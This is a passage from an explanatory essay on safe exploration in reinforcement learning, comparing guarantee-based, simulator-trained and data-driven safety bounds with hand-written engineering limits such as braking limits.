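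Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, offer a stronger guarantee in exchange for more prior knowledge. Their agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. It may enter a new state only if three conditions hold:

- nearby measurements and a known Lipschitz constant show that the state is safe;
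- the agent can get there through safe states;
- it can also get back.

With high probability, this agent never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without a safe starting location. The guarantee also does not cover good states beyond a dangerous gap, so the agent may never reach them.

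Turchetta and colleagues tested their rover in a simulated Martian landscape of 120 by 70 metres, where it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that didn't check whether it could return got stuck, and one that ignored slopes attempted an unsafe climb. But the successful run did not use the theorem's settings, which would have made the rover very cautious. The researchers instead fixed the width of the error band by hand, the kind of shortcut that later failed in the SafeOpt tests, and aimed for safety at each step rather than over the whole run.

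### Practising in a simulator

An agent can also make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy there from all kinds of starting situations, so that it learns to steer back to a stable state. A separate policy then learns to reach goals. At each step, a neural network estimates how well the safety policy could still rescue the agent, and the safety policy takes over if the estimate is too low.

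This works only if the environment behaves much the same everywhere, so that a drone that can steady itself in one place can also do so in another. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do not prove a theorem. They say one would require strong assumptions about the dynamics and a nearly perfect safety policy.

In tests on a cart that balances a pole, the method's worst run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps of exploration. Its worst run on a drone had 7 in a million. Some runs had none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98% of its goals on the cart, compared with 70% for the safer agent. On the drone, the two reached about the same share of their goals.

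The number of mistakes depended heavily on the practice phase. One of the cart's safety policies led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. With the main settings, every mistake on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the networks' danger estimates had differed sharply beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had too little practice in such states.

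These results are impressive for a method without a hand-written shield, but both phases took place in the same simulated environments, so the experiments don't show how well the safety policy would work on a real drone that differs from its simulation.

### Old records and accepted accidents

A new agent can learn from an earlier policy's records without the danger of collecting them, but whoever collected them already took that risk. The records also cover only what the earlier policy did. A careful driver's records contain plenty of gentle braking and few skids, so they have the least data on the events that matter most for a limit on skidding.

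The remaining choice is to accept some violations, as SPICE does with its unprotected first policy. This is reasonable when a crash only spoils a trial. Fiedler and colleagues suggest different algorithms for such cases, because allowing a few crashes permits bolder exploration and produces better final policies. But a more accurate estimate of the accident rate requires more accidents. If accidents are rare and independent, the estimate has a typical error of about 20% after 25 accidents and about 10% after 100.

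### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the period in which the agent collected its data. Goodall and Belardinelli, for instance, assume that disturbances come from one fixed distribution with a known range. If a disturbance such as wind later exceeds that range, their theorem no longer applies.

A system can have a good overall safety record and still be dangerous in a rare condition. Suppose a car completes 3 million trials without an accident, 3,000 of them on wet roads. We can then say with 95% confidence that the overall accident probability is at most about one in a million per trial. For wet roads, the same method gives an upper bound of only about one in a thousand, because it can use only the 3,000 wet trials. If the car moves to a rainy city, the wet-road bound is the relevant one, and if the record contains no wet trials, it provides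 no bound for wet roads.

Opponents are even harder to learn about through exploration, because a strategic opponent need not have a fixed probability of each action for the agent to estimate. An agent might meet a rival drone a million times and see it turn left every time. A new rival may still turn right, or the old one may change its habits once it notices that the agent relies on them. A limit on the drone's speed holds whatever its strategy, as long as the new drone isn't a faster model.

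Hand-written limits can also be wrong when conditions change, as a braking limit for dry roads is on ice. But an engineer who knows why tyres lose grip can write a separate limit for ice before the car has driven on it, while a program with data only from dry roads has no basis for doing so.

### The evidence behind hand-written bounds

People who favour learning can fairly reply that the engineer's limits also rest on finite experience. Nobody has tested every car, so a braking limit of 8 m/s² is a generalisation from a sample too. A learned bound at least comes with a stated confidence, which a hand-written one usually lacks.

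The reply is strongest where the bound describes people or some other process for which we have no reliable theory. For example, a bound fitted to the European radar records would have described pilots' responses more accurately than the hand-written one in the ACAS X model.

This reply is weaker for physical limits. On a level road, friction limits an ordinary car's braking to μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.8, this is about 7.8 m/s². The evidence for this relation comes from many different tyres, vehicles and surfaces, so it applies to cars that the agent has never seen. The engineer can also use it to work out what would break the limit, such as stickier tyres or a racing car's downforce. The reply is correct about the value of μ, which still comes from a sample. But the engineer has to estimate one number with a known meaning,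 while a program without the theory has to learn a limit for every state and action.

The stated confidence of a learned bound also depends on assumptions. In the SafeOpt experiment with the norm set too low, only 86.6% of runs were safe, although the stated confidence was 99%. A confidence level accounts for unlucky samples, but not for the chance that the kernel is unsuitable, the trials were not independent or conditions have changed. For those risks, the user of a learned bound has to rely on the same kind of judgement as an engineer who writes a limit by hand.
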